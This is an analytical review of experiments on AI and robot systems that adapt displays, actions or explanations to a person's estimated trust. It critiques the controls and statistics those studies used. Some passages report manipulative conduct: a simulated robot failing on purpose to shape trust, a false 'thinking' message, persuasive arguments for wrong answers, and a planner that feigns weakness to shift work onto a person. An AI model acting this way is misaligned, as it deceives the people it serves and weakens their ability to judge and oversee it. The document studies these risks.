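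Across all buildings, someone who read every image correctly would average 5 seconds, compared with 7 for someone who always wears heavy armour and 8 for someone who always follows the robot. The images could therefore save someone who always follows the robot up to 3 seconds per building, more than the 2.27-second difference between the average response times for low and high workload. If the reward counted this saving, the images might be worth showing even at ζ = 0.50. Real participants will misread some images, so they would save less time, possibly less than the extra time they spend reading.

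Raising ζ brings the images back, but only because it reduces the penalty for slow answers. The controller still chooses them for their effect on trust. Under this formula, a misleading display that lowered trust by the same amount, with the same effect on workload, would earn the same reward. The ethics of withholding or distorting information is a separate question, but the formula does nothing to discourage it. One fix would be to measure how often people make the right choice with each display and use those rates instead of the fixed 30% and 70%. The experiment tested every display separately, so its records should contain the necessary data.

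### Rewarding calibrated trust directly

Another option is to reward the controller when trust matches reliability. *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Akash, Jain and Misu, 2020) did this for a simulated car that steered, accelerated and braked while a driver supervised and could take over. The controller could switch on coloured boxes that marked the cars and pedestrians ahead. The controller gained 1 point when trust and reliability were both high or both low, and lost 1 point when one was high and the other low. At medium reliability it scored 0 whatever the trust level. Unlike the armour model, this model let trust and workload affect each other.

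Reliability was measured by how far before the line the car stopped at an intersection. More than 15 metres counted as high reliability and less than 5 as low. This distance reflects how cautiously the car drove, which may not be the same as how much a driver should trust it.

When reliability was high and no pedestrians were present, the policy showed the boxes only to drivers with low workload, but it switched them on when reliability was low. This is hard to reconcile with the reward, which favours low trust in an unreliable car, because the fitted model predicts that the boxes help keep trust high in that situation. Akash and colleagues say that the boxes help the driver make an informed decision. That is a good reason to show them, but the reward does not count informed decisions here or in the armour task. The model was also fitted to data from only ten drivers, and the researchers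 had not yet tested the policy on anyone.

Both controllers use one model for all operators. *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* (2020) sorts participants in a reconnaissance task into "Followers", who trust automation readily, and "Preservers", who do not. The two groups' models lead to different policies for choosing the display, which suggests that a single policy would calibrate trust less well across the population. To use separate policies, a controller would have to work out early in the mission which group the operator belonged to. Testing for this would be useful because the trait would matter at every later building, but Q-MDP does not account for that benefit.

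## Do adaptive controllers outperform fixed ones?

Several experiments have found that an adaptive controller did better than a particular fixed design. Showing that adapting to the person caused the improvement is harder, and whether an experiment can do so depends on what the researchers compared the controller with.

An adaptive display may lead to better decisions than one that never includes the thermal images simply because the images are useful. In that case, showing them at every building would work at least as well. A fair test therefore compares the controller with each fixed level on the same task. It also needs a control that changes the display about as often but does not respond to the person, for instance by replaying the sequence of displays that the controller produced for someone else. If people do just as well with the replayed sequence, the benefit comes from the mixture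 of displays, and the estimate of trust adds nothing. Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as better, because an adaptive display can improve one measure while worsening another, and someone who picks the measure afterwards may well find one that favours adaptation.

### A compromise that designers can tune

Akash and colleagues tested the armour controller on new participants in two studies. In the first, 100 people each completed one mission with the fullest display at every building and two under adaptive policies, with ζ (the weight on good decisions relative to quick answers) set to 0.50 in one and 0.95 in the other. In the second, 97 people each completed one mission with the fullest display, one with the sensor bar but no images, and one under the adaptive policy with ζ set to 0.91. The order of missions was random. Neither study included a mission with the recommendation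 alone, so the figures for that display come from the 196 people in the original experiment.

With the fullest display, people lost the least time to bad choices of armour but took the longest to answer. The adaptive policies fell between the fullest and simplest displays on both measures, and came closer to the fullest display as ζ increased. At ζ = 0.91, people chose armour better than with the sensor bar alone but answered more slowly. Statistical tests confirmed that the type of display affected both measures, but these tests detect any difference among the displays, so they would come out positive even if the adaptive policies added nothing.

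A coin toss could also produce results between the two extremes. In an invented example, people spend 120 seconds searching and 20 seconds answering when they see only recommendations, and 90 seconds searching and 40 answering when they see everything. If the software chose between the two displays by tossing a coin at each building, people would spend roughly 105 seconds searching and 30 answering. A biased coin would move the result towards either extreme, much as ζ does. The controller would have to do better than the coin to show that its estimates of trust were useful, for instance by cutting the search to 95 seconds with the same 30 seconds of answering.

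Akash and colleagues did not run that comparison in these two studies, and practice may have affected their 2019 comparison with random displays. They also report search time and answering time separately and don't test whether any adaptive policy reduced total time, which participants were trying to reduce. Their results support the modest claim that designers can use ζ to choose how much speed to give up for better decisions.

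### A robot that starts with the bottles

Other controllers adapt what a robot does instead of what it displays. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a person and a robot arm clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object instead. The team scored points as follows:

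| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these scores, letting the robot take the glass is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75%. The threshold for the can is 67%, and failure with a bottle loses no points.

The robot's model of the person is a POMDP in which trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, is the hidden state. Successes tend to raise trust and failures tend to lower it. The model converts trust into the person's belief *b* that the robot will succeed with a given object, and then into the chance that the person lets it continue:

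chance of letting the robot continue = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)), where v = b × score for success + (1 − b) × score for failure

Someone who thinks the robot has an even chance of succeeding with each object (*b* = 0.5) would let it take a bottle 62% of the time, the can 27% and the glass 5%. If *b* rose to 0.9, they would let it take the glass 86% of the time. The robot therefore benefits most from trust when it reaches for the glass, and it can build that trust by taking bottles, where people have little reason to stop it.

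Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people. Including trust improved the fit only slightly over a simpler model in which people's beliefs never change. They then compared two robots, neither of which ever failed, using 201 people who watched videos online and 20 who worked with a real arm. One robot ignored trust and took the most valuable objects first. The other planned with the trust model, starting with the bottles and leaving the glass until last.

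Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points, both online and with a real arm, because people interrupted it less. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With the real arm, nobody stopped the trust-aware robot from taking the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trust-aware robot did better because it attempted the glass after trust had risen.

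This is good evidence that a robot should take trust into account when choosing the order of its tasks, but weaker evidence that it should estimate each person's trust during the task. The experiment did not include a robot programmed always to take the bottles, then the can, then the glass, which might have done equally well without estimating anything.

### Trust, results or a good match

More trust always helped in those experiments because the robot never failed. Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try loses the team 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), so the person should step in. In this version the robot could also fail on purpose, and a bottle was worth only 0.3 points.

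Over 10,000 simulated runs, a robot built to maximise the team's score averaged −1.36 points, and one built to maximise trust averaged −1.65. The score-maximising robot reached for the can first to gauge the person's trust. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would be more likely to step in when it reached for the glass. The trust-maximising robot reached for the glass first, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to prevent a failure.

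No people took part in these runs, so the difference follows from the fitted model and may not hold for real teams. It does agree with the 2019 armour experiment, in which Akash and colleagues found that raising trust is not always beneficial. The simulation also shows that a controller can benefit from testing the person, which a Q-MDP controller never does. Chen and colleagues used a different solver, and their robot reached for the can partly to learn from the person's reaction.

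Researchers have judged trust-adaptive systems by how much people trust them, by the team's results, and by how well trust matches trustworthiness. These measures can conflict, and success on one may mean little for the others. Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Trust-Aware Control of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Interactions with Human Drivers*, used the first measure. They designed an automated car that accounts for the human driver behind it, and modelled that driver's trust as "explicability", or how understandable the car's plan is to the driver. Their controller optimised explicability along with its other goals and achieved more trust than a controller that ignored explicability. This result shows that the optimisation worked, but not that the driver behind was safer or that the extra trust was deserved.

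*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* notes that directly assessing calibration requires comparing people's trust with independent evidence of how well the system performs. Asking people whether their trust is well placed measures only their opinion of it.

Aiming for the best result can also mean that trust no longer matches reliability. The armour robot is equally reliable whichever armour it recommends, but its controller works best when people have low trust in a recommendation of light armour and high trust in a recommendation of heavy armour. Matching trust to reliability would mean aiming for the same level in both cases, which would waste time. If the controller minimised lost time instead, people would be left with a distorted idea of how accurate the robot is. Designers have to choose between these goals before they can test whether a controller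 succeeds.

### Earning trust over repeated tasks

Zahedi, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, did include a control condition in which the robot's behaviour varied at random. Participants supervised a simulated robot through ten rounds of errands, such as fetching coffee. Their map of the building differed from the robot's more accurate one, so the robot's most efficient route could look wrong to them. In each round the robot took either that route or a less efficient one that made sense on the participant's map. Participants could watch the robot and stop it if necessary, or leave it alone and earn extra points by labelling images.

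Zahedi and colleagues compared a trust-aware robot with three others, each used by a different group of people. The trust-aware robot took the route people expected while their trust was in the lower half of the scale, and switched to the lowest-cost route once trust was in the upper half. The others always took the expected route, always took the lowest-cost route, or chose between the two at random. In the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the lowest-cost route. The robot that always took the expected route gained trust somewhat faster than the trust-aware robot, but its average total of route cost plus minutes people spent watching was 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware robot.

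Most of that gap comes from the cost of one route. The robot's task depended on the participant's current trust. In the task for the highest trust level, the expected route had a cost of 500 and the lowest-cost route 19, while in the other tasks the expected route had a cost between 8 and 17. If its cost had been 17 at the highest level too, the total for ten rounds, including 3 minutes of watching in each, could not have exceeded about 200. The trust-aware robot's total might still have been lower, but the difference would not have been twentyfold.

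The comparison with the random robot is more informative, because both groups saw a mixture of routes. People ended up trusting the robot more when it took the expected route early and the efficient one later, which suggests the timing mattered. But the two groups may not have seen the same proportion of each route. A fixed schedule of a few expected routes followed by efficient ones might have worked as well as adapting to each person.

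Two features of the design further limit the result. The robot learned people's trust from a four-item questionnaire after every round instead of inferring it, so the experiment tested how the robot planned but not how well it could estimate trust. Zahedi and colleagues also excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, reasoning that these people had not seen enough of its behaviour. The published statistics imply that each comparison between two groups kept 28 to 31 of the 41 to 44 people originally assigned. Since people who trust a robot watch it less, the exclusion rule may have removed some of the people who came to trust it fastest.

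### Warning people who rely on a machine too much

A system can also leave people alone until they seem to be making a mistake. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, asked online participants to fly a simulated drone along a road and check it for potholes. At each checkpoint they could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves. Automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but a storm after the sixth checkpoint reduced its accuracy to 50%. The researchers had designed the photographs so that people examining them would be right at least 75% of the time.

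An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the drone was. One group had only this indicator. For four other groups, the software also gave a cue when a participant chose automatic inspection during the storm and had done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or a written message: "This choice might not be a good idea."

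During the storm, people without cues inspected 22% of the later checkpoints themselves, compared with 15% in good weather, but the difference was not significant. People given the written message inspected 63% during the storm. Sensitivity, a measure of how well people's answers distinguish roads with potholes from roads without, was 0.92 with the message and 0.38 without any cue, where zero is no better than guessing. None of the other cues led to significantly more manual inspection than the indicator alone.

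Accuracy was 72% with the message and 60% without cues, but it did not differ significantly across the five groups. The experiment could easily have missed a real improvement, because only 18 to 29 people were left in each group. It began with 194 participants, but 78 steered the drone off course and did not finish in time. A gain of about that size is still what one would expect. People who inspected the later checkpoints themselves were right about 88% of the time. If they inspected 63% of checkpoints instead of 22%, and the drone was right at half of the rest, accuracy would rise from about 58% to 74%.

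This experiment comes closest to showing that an adaptive design can beat a sensible fixed one, since people could see the reliability figure throughout and most did not act on it. But the message differed from the indicator in wording as well as timing, because it told people that their choice was probably wrong instead of leaving them to work that out. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the same message throughout the storm, whatever they chose.

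The software also had accurate information about when the drone had become unreliable, because the researchers controlled the weather. A real drone would have to detect this itself. Choosing automatic inspection also doesn't always mean trusting it too much, since it was quicker than checking by hand and participants had a time limit.

Adaptation may be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve decisions, because constant information takes effort to monitor. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, describe a method by Fukuchi and Yamada that predicts how a confidence cue will affect a person's reliance and shows it only when it is likely to help. The method reduced the number of cues while avoiding over-reliance and under-reliance. Fewer cues would benefit an operator with several things to watch.

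### How well the machine knows its own limits

Warmsley and colleagues studied the other half of calibration, the machine's estimate of its own ability. People worked with software that labelled pictures of animals and vehicles and asked for help when it was unsure. In the first of two rounds, it asked whenever its confidence fell below a threshold that started at 50%. The threshold dropped by 5 points when the person ignored a request and rose by 5 when the person stepped in without being asked. In the second round, a neural network decided when to ask, using the software's confidence and a prediction of the person's trust.

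Each participant worked with two versions of the software, both right 80% of the time. One version used the probability it gave to its chosen label as its confidence, which is a poor guide to whether the label is correct. The other estimated confidence with a separate network trained to recognise the software's mistakes. In the first round, the better estimate raised the team's accuracy from 90% to 95% and reported trust by about 34%. Over 50 pictures, people took over unnecessarily about 4 times instead of 9, and let about 2 mistakes through instead of 5.

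Only eight people took part in each round, all of them engineers or scientists at the company that ran the study. Both versions also adapted to the person, so the experiment does not test whether adapting helps. But it does suggest that what looks like a trust problem is partly caused by the software's poor estimate of its own abilities. Even a perfect estimate of the person's trust would not stop the software from asking for help at the wrong moments.

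### Army pilots and control handovers

In aviation, automation more often adapts by taking over tasks than by changing a display. For *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a US Army report dated November 2025, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 military pilots in a desktop simulation where they watched warning lights, tuned radios, tracked a target and managed fuel. When a pilot's estimated workload was too high, the software took over a task or suggested doing so, and when it was too low, the software returned the task or suggested that the pilot take it back.

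The software made these decisions by calculating workload from the combination of tasks in progress, without measuring anything about the pilot. The researchers call the system "pseudo-adaptive". Two pilots facing the same tasks would get the same workload estimate even if only one was coping easily. Every pilot used four versions of the system, which differed in whether a panel explained the automation and whether handovers were forced or left to the pilot. All four versions adapted, so the study cannot show whether adapting beats a fixed division of work.

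Pilots understood the situation better when they controlled the handovers. Their comprehension scores were 0.85 without the panel and 0.82 with it, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 when handovers were forced. A combined measure of trust was also higher with voluntary handovers, but the panel had no significant effect on it. That measure relied heavily on eye tracking and counted less time spent watching an automated task as more trust. Pilots' questionnaire ratings of trust did not differ significantly. The automation performed most tasks at only about 80%, so watching it less was not clearly good.

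Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the panel increased workload and made it harder to predict what would happen next, and they recommend hiding it by default. Their published averages do not fit these conclusions. By their scoring rules, pilots divided their attention between tasks more efficiently with the panel, and their prediction scores averaged about 0.63 with it and 0.29 without. Pilots rated their workload about the same either way. Designers should not rely on the recommendation until someone resolves this discrepancy.

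### What the studies compared

Of the studies in the table, only the one by Zahedi and colleagues included a robot that varied its behaviour at random, and participants in that study reported their trust in the robot instead of having it estimated. None of these experiments therefore tested whether a controller that infers trust does better than one that varies its behaviour at random.

| Study | What adapted | People | Compared with | Result |
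|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash and colleagues | Information on display | 100 and 97 | Fixed displays | Between the simplest and fullest displays on decisions and speed |
| Chen and colleagues | Order of the robot's actions | 201 online, 20 in person | Robot that ignored trust | Higher team scores and fewer interruptions |
| Zahedi and colleagues | Expected or cheapest route | 79 before exclusions | Each route every time, and a random choice | Cheaper than always taking the expected route; more trust than the other two |
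| Okamura and Yamada | Warnings about over-reliance | 116 | Constant reliability indicator | Written message increased manual checks and sensitivity; no significant gain in accuracy |
| Warmsley and colleagues | Requests for help | 8 in each of two rounds | Same system with a worse confidence estimate | More trust and better team accuracy |
| Vogl and colleagues | Which tasks the software performed, based on task load | 24 pilots | Other versions of the same adaptive system | Better comprehension with voluntary handovers |

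## Does adapting to trust help people who use AI assistants?

An AI assistant can respond to a user's trust by adding an argument for or against its own answer, or by making the user wait before accepting it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried both in experiments using self-reported trust. Other researchers have built assistants that compare trust with a running score of the system's performance, or that learn what kind of help to offer from each user's mistakes.

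### Mistakes at high and low trust

Each participant in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments worked through 30 problems. They first answered each problem alone, then saw the assistant's answer and confidence score, and then gave a final answer. After the software revealed the correct answer, they rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered school science questions with two options each, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for invented patients. Without the assistant, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%.

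Most of the experiments used a simulated assistant. One version was right 71% of the time and gave accurate confidence scores. Another, which only laypeople used, was right 64% of the time and gave confidence scores that were too high. Srinivasan and Thomason measured reliance only on problems where the participant's first answer differed from the assistant's, because people who already agreed with it almost always kept their answer.

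Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. But they also rejected more of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low. The assistant probably has to give different explanations to correct these two mistakes, offering trusting doctors a reason to doubt its advice and distrustful doctors a reason to consider it.

### Arguments, pauses and a false message

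A trust-adaptive intervention is a change that the assistant makes only when trust is above or below a threshold. The researchers tried four of them:

| Change | When the assistant made it | Result at those moments, compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation supporting its answer | Trust below 5 | Under-reliance fell 13–31%; accuracy rose 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation, giving reasons its answer might be wrong | Trust above 8 | Over-reliance fell 10–23%; accuracy rose 8–20% |
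| 10-second pause before the user could give a final answer | Trust above 8 | Less inappropriate reliance and better accuracy |
| "The AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before the advice | Trust below 5 | No real improvement |

Each group contained either 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. All of the gains from counter-explanations and most of those from supporting explanations were statistically significant. When the assistant used both kinds of explanation, each at its own threshold, users made better decisions overall than with either kind alone. The researchers tested this combination only with the version of the assistant that gave accurate confidence scores.

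The "thinking" message was false, because the assistant did no extra reasoning while it was displayed. The researchers hoped it would make distrustful users take the advice more seriously. The pause at high trust gave users no new information either, but it came after the advice, when they could think about what the assistant had said. Both delays appeared only in the science task.

Waiting may also explain part of the benefit of supporting explanations. Users who saw one had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, and no group had a similar wait after the advice without an explanation when trust was low. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations under instructions to argue convincingly for an option even if it was wrong, so distrustful users sometimes read a persuasive case for a mistake. The sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates still fell by 9–38%,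 so any rise in over-reliance was smaller than the fall in under-reliance.

### Explanations all the time or only sometimes

Showing supporting explanations on every problem made doctors' decisions less accurate. When laypeople had low trust in the assistant with accurate confidence scores, these constant explanations led them to reject more of its correct advice than they did with no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see an explanation every time encounter many misleading ones and stop trusting explanations. Showing counter-explanations on every problem also helped less than showing them adaptively, and with the overconfident assistant it left highly trusting users worse off than showing no explanations.

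This pattern suggests that adaptation helps but does not establish it. The published significance tests compare the adaptive groups with people who saw no explanations, not with people who saw them every time. No group saw explanations on a random selection of problems either, so the results don't rule out that showing one on every third problem would have worked just as well.

Another fixed design gives both sides of the argument every time. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had high school graduates judge a language model's answers to difficult entrance-exam problems, half of which it had got wrong. The results for three of the groups, each of 25 people, were as follows:

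| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 58.0% | 74.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 46.9% | 67.7% |

The one-sided explanation made people more likely to accept any answer, while the two-sided explanation helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could be due to chance. Each person saw only eight problems, too few to show whether two-sided explanations lose their effect with repetition. A trust-adaptive assistant would need to outperform two-sided explanations to justify its added complexity, and nobody has yet compared the two.

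### The same idea with a language model

Srinivasan and Thomason also replaced the simulation with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. The software ran each science question through the model ten times, used the most common answer as the advice, and used the share of runs that gave that answer as the confidence score. If the user's trust was low, the assistant added the reasoning from one of the runs that had reached that answer. If trust was high, it added the reasoning from a run that had reached the other answer, if there was one. These explanations were at least arguments the model had produced while trying to answer the question, whereas GPT-4o had written its explanations on request.

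When users' trust was low or high, their accuracy was 58.4% with the ordinary assistant and 67.8% with the adaptive one. Users with low trust rejected 65.1% of the ordinary assistant's correct advice but 44.4% of the adaptive assistant's. Users with high trust accepted 56.4% of the ordinary assistant's wrong advice and 42.4% of the adaptive assistant's.

The gain over a whole session is smaller, because the assistant adapts only some of the time. Suppose that on five of a user's 30 questions, trust is extreme and the user disagrees with the assistant. An improvement of 9.4 percentage points on those questions would add roughly one correct answer every two sessions. The experiment compared two groups of 30 people, one with the adaptive assistant and one with no explanations, so it cannot show whether adapting works better than explaining every time.

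The result may not carry over to much stronger models. If an assistant is rarely wrong, high trust is usually justified, and most counter-explanations will cast doubt on correct answers.

### How far the results reach

The main analysis pools every relevant decision, so someone who often distrusts the assistant counts many times in the low-trust results. The trends were similar when the researchers weighted users equally and included only those with at least three relevant decisions. But most groups then had fewer than ten users for measuring over-reliance or under-reliance, and fewer than five for measuring the two together.

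Sorting decisions by trust causes another problem, because the explanations can themselves change trust. If they raise trust among the more open-minded sceptics, the remaining low-trust decisions come from the most stubborn users. The low-trust groups using the adaptive and ordinary assistants then contain different kinds of people, which could make the adaptive assistant look better or worse than it is.

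A real assistant would also have to infer trust or keep asking about it. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an assistant that uses physiological and behavioural signals to predict when someone is struggling with a web-based task. In an experiment with 32 people, using these predictions to time offers of help improved accuracy, reduced workload and led people to accept the help more often. But the assistant was responding to mental overload rather than trust, and a struggling user may trust it completely or not at all.

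Perhaps the most important limit is that participants learned the correct answer after every problem. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the consistently right model 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48% of the time. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

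Repeated use without feedback does not seem to be enough to calibrate people's trust in a system. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 members of the British public to rate an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions, without telling them which predictions were correct. Their trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Showing them examples of confident and unconfident predictions beforehand made little difference, and warning them that blurring or rotating an image could change the prediction had only limited effects. In such settings, a trust rating of 9 out of 10 contains little information about the assistant's accuracy, and a controller that acts on it may be correcting something unrelated to the user's mistakes.

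Even with feedback, a threshold on trust can flag users whose level of trust is reasonable. The doctors were right 74% of the time on their own and their assistant 71%, so a doctor who ignored it would have done slightly better than one who always followed it. Low trust in that assistant was not obviously a mistake, but the software treated it as one. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that, conversely, high trust does little harm when the AI is much more accurate than the user. They suggest that future assistants could check whether the user's trust matches the assistant's trustworthiness.

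### Measuring the gap between trust and trustworthiness

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that makes this comparison at every step. Fifteen people used it for legal, financial or hiring tasks. The software kept two scores between 0 and 1, one for how trustworthy the chatbot currently was and one for how much the user trusted it, and calculated:

gap = user's estimated trust − chatbot's estimated trustworthiness

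The trust score depended mainly on whether the user accepted each response, and ratings of qualities such as reliability made up about 15% of it. The trustworthiness score came from a hidden human observer, who recorded good and bad events, rated their severity and sometimes introduced faults on purpose.

If the gap exceeded a threshold in either direction, the software classed the user as over-trusting or under-trusting. In one legal session, the user's trust was 0.876 when a fault lowered the chatbot's score to 0.492, a gap of 0.384 and far above the threshold of 0.06. The chatbot showed over-trusting users a warning and under-trusting users a reassurance. It could also give the underlying language model an extra instruction. The design called for explanations of the system's limits when users trusted it too much, and for explanations or corrections of faulty answers when they trusted it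 too little. In practice, the hidden observer chose these instructions.

Ding and colleagues wanted to find out whether the loop behaved as designed, and did not set out to show that it helped users. The records of 144 steps revealed three departures from their own requirements:

- **Starting score.** The chatbot began each session at 0.925, a figure taken from a general knowledge benchmark, while users' initial trust averaged 0.658. All 15 people therefore counted as under-trusting before they had used it.
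- **Sensitivity to risk.** Legal tasks had the lowest threshold so that the system would intervene most readily there. It was in a state calling for a remedy on 64% of legal steps, compared with 69% for hiring and 82% for finance, because the gaps in legal sessions were smaller.
- **Choice of remedy.** The design prescribed explanations for over-trust, but corrections worked better at closing the gap. They narrowed it in all six observed cases, while explanations that added context narrowed it in only one of four.

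The remedies had different effects because of how the observer scored the chatbot. It counted a corrected answer in the chatbot's favour, which raised the chatbot's score towards the user's trust. In the same legal session, a correction brought the score from 0.492 back up to 0.730, which closed the gap with the user's trust of 0.695. The user's trust did not have to fall, and in three of the six cases it rose. Added context did not change the chatbot's score, but it raised the user's trust in three of the four cases, which widened the gap.

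Correcting the answer is a sensible response to over-trust, since it removes the mistake the user might have relied on. But the six cases provide little evidence about whether users learned to spot mistakes, and the scoring rule almost guaranteed the result. The observer also knew about many of the faults because it had introduced them. A real chatbot would have to find its own errors, and if it could, it should correct them however much the user trusts it.

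The displayed messages had very little effect on users' trust. On 21 of the 26 over-trusting steps where only the warning appeared, the user's trust score did not change. Trust scores also stayed the same after 16 of the 25 drops in the chatbot's performance, which suggests that many users did not notice the faults or did not mind them.

### Learning from results instead of measuring trust

Another approach does not estimate trust as an attitude. A contextual bandit is an algorithm that picks one of several options based on the circumstances of each decision, then adjusts its future choices according to the reward. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, use one to predict the best answer from the facts of the case and the opinions of the person and the AI. Their indicator then marks each opinion as one to trust if it agrees with the prediction.

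One definition of miscalibration is the difference between the highest reward a team could have earned and the reward it did earn. Under this definition, every bad decision is a failure of trust, even when the person and the AI made the same mistake.

Henrique and Santos tested the indicator on records from three earlier studies, in which people predicted the outcomes of speed dates, judged the risk that released defendants would break the terms of their release, and classified growths in the colon. They report 10–38% higher rewards. For the colon data, the published scores imply that doctors with AI help were right about 85% of the time, the AI alone 87% and the best version of the indicator 96%. Another version was right only about 75% of the time, and a different algorithm did best on each dataset, so a designer could not simply pick one in advance.

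The 96% may also be too high. The researchers shuffled 8,619 diagnoses of only 504 growths, so the algorithm often received a growth after it had learned the correct diagnosis from another doctor's attempt. If the recorded details let it recognise the repeats, it could have memorised some answers instead of learning whom to trust. The researchers also did not show the indicator to anyone making a decision, so it is unknown whether people would follow it.

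Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a contextual bandit on live users in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*. Their system, Modiste, estimates how often a person makes mistakes on similar problems with each form of help. It usually chooses the form with the lowest expected error, but occasionally tries the others. In one task, 30 people identified animals in pictures, either alone, with a model's prediction or with the combined opinion of other people. The researchers had blurred the evidence so that each kind of help was reliable for different animals. People made significantly fewer errors with the best version of Modiste than with any fixed form of help, and fewer than with a policy based on what had worked for most people in a pilot study.

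That second comparison separates the benefit of personalisation from that of a good general rule, but each version had only five users and the task was built to reward switching. In the other task, 50 people answered questions on subjects such as biology and mathematics, with or without a language model. Modiste did better than leaving people to work alone but no better than always giving them the model. Most people did better with the model, so there was little to personalise.

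Srinivasan and Thomason object that Modiste assumes people will keep using each form of help in the same way, when good or bad experiences with it may change how they respond. However, in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues found that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable throughout the study. Personality measures did little to predict this rate, so an assistant would have to learn it from the person's behaviour. If such habits matter more than momentary trust, an assistant could identify them early and would not need to track trust from one problem to the next.

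### Thresholds in place of planning

These assistants work in much the same loop as the armour controller, and most of them also adjust the information that accompanies a recommendation, but they don't look as far ahead. The armour controller takes account of a display's effects at later buildings. Srinivasan and Thomason's assistant only checks whether trust is below 5 or above 8, and the chatbot built by Ding and colleagues only checks the size of the gap. A contextual bandit learns from results, but it treats each choice as having no effect on later circumstances. None of these designs could arrive at the table-clearing robot's strategy of starting with easy tasks to earn trust for a harder one.

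A threshold rule needs no data on how trust changes, and anyone can read it and see when it will apply. However, it doesn't account for how its own interventions affect trust. If a counter-explanation cuts a user's trust from 9 to 4, the assistant will switch to supporting explanations on the next problem, but it can't assess whether a milder counter-explanation would have prevented such a large drop.

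Some designs for assistants account for later effects. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) use existing data to learn a policy for when and how an assistant should help. For each decision, the assistant can offer no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request. The choice depends on the AI's uncertainty, the person's knowledge and how much they enjoy thinking hard. An explanation without a recommendation might reduce accuracy now but teach the person something useful for later decisions. A rule based only on whether current trust crosses a threshold can't account for that tradeoff.

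## When does the best policy for the system mislead the person?

A controller that plans ahead may score best when a person believes something false. This can happen when the controller's reward depends on what the person does, its actions change the person's beliefs or trust, its model predicts those changes, and it plans more than one step ahead. The controller searches for whatever raises its score most, and changing the person's beliefs is one way to raise it, so it can deceive without being programmed to.

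These four conditions do not guarantee manipulation. The table-clearing robot built by Chen and colleagues met all of them, and when it was reliable it earned trust by moving bottles successfully. Whether the best policy misleads people depends on the reactions the model predicts, and sometimes on whether their goals conflict with the system's.

### A robot that brings one plate

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) works through a small game in which a robot and a person lay a table over two rounds. In each round, at most one of them can bring plates, up to a maximum of two. Every plate on the table at the end earns each of them a point. Whoever carries *u* plates in a round loses θ × *u*² points for the effort, where θ (theta) is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. The robot knows both values of θ, but the person knows only their own.

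If the person also knew the robot's figure, the robot would bring two plates each round and the person none. The robot would score 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person would score 4. The reverse arrangement would also be stable, but Losey and Sadigh assume the one that is worse for the robot.

Suppose the robot brings only one plate in the first round. A second plate would have added 1 point and 3θ of effort, so a robot with nothing to gain from the person's ignorance would leave it behind only if θ were at least 1/3. A trusting person assumes the robot is of this kind, concludes that carrying is hard for it, and brings two plates in the second round.

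| | Robot brings | Person brings | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person knows the robot's costs | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Person trusts the robot | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot scores 2.8 points instead of 2.4, the person loses 2, and the table is one plate short. The robot acted as a weaker robot would, so the person reasonably concluded that it was one, although the robot told no lie. The planner has no goal of deceiving anyone and chose this behavior only because it scores higher.

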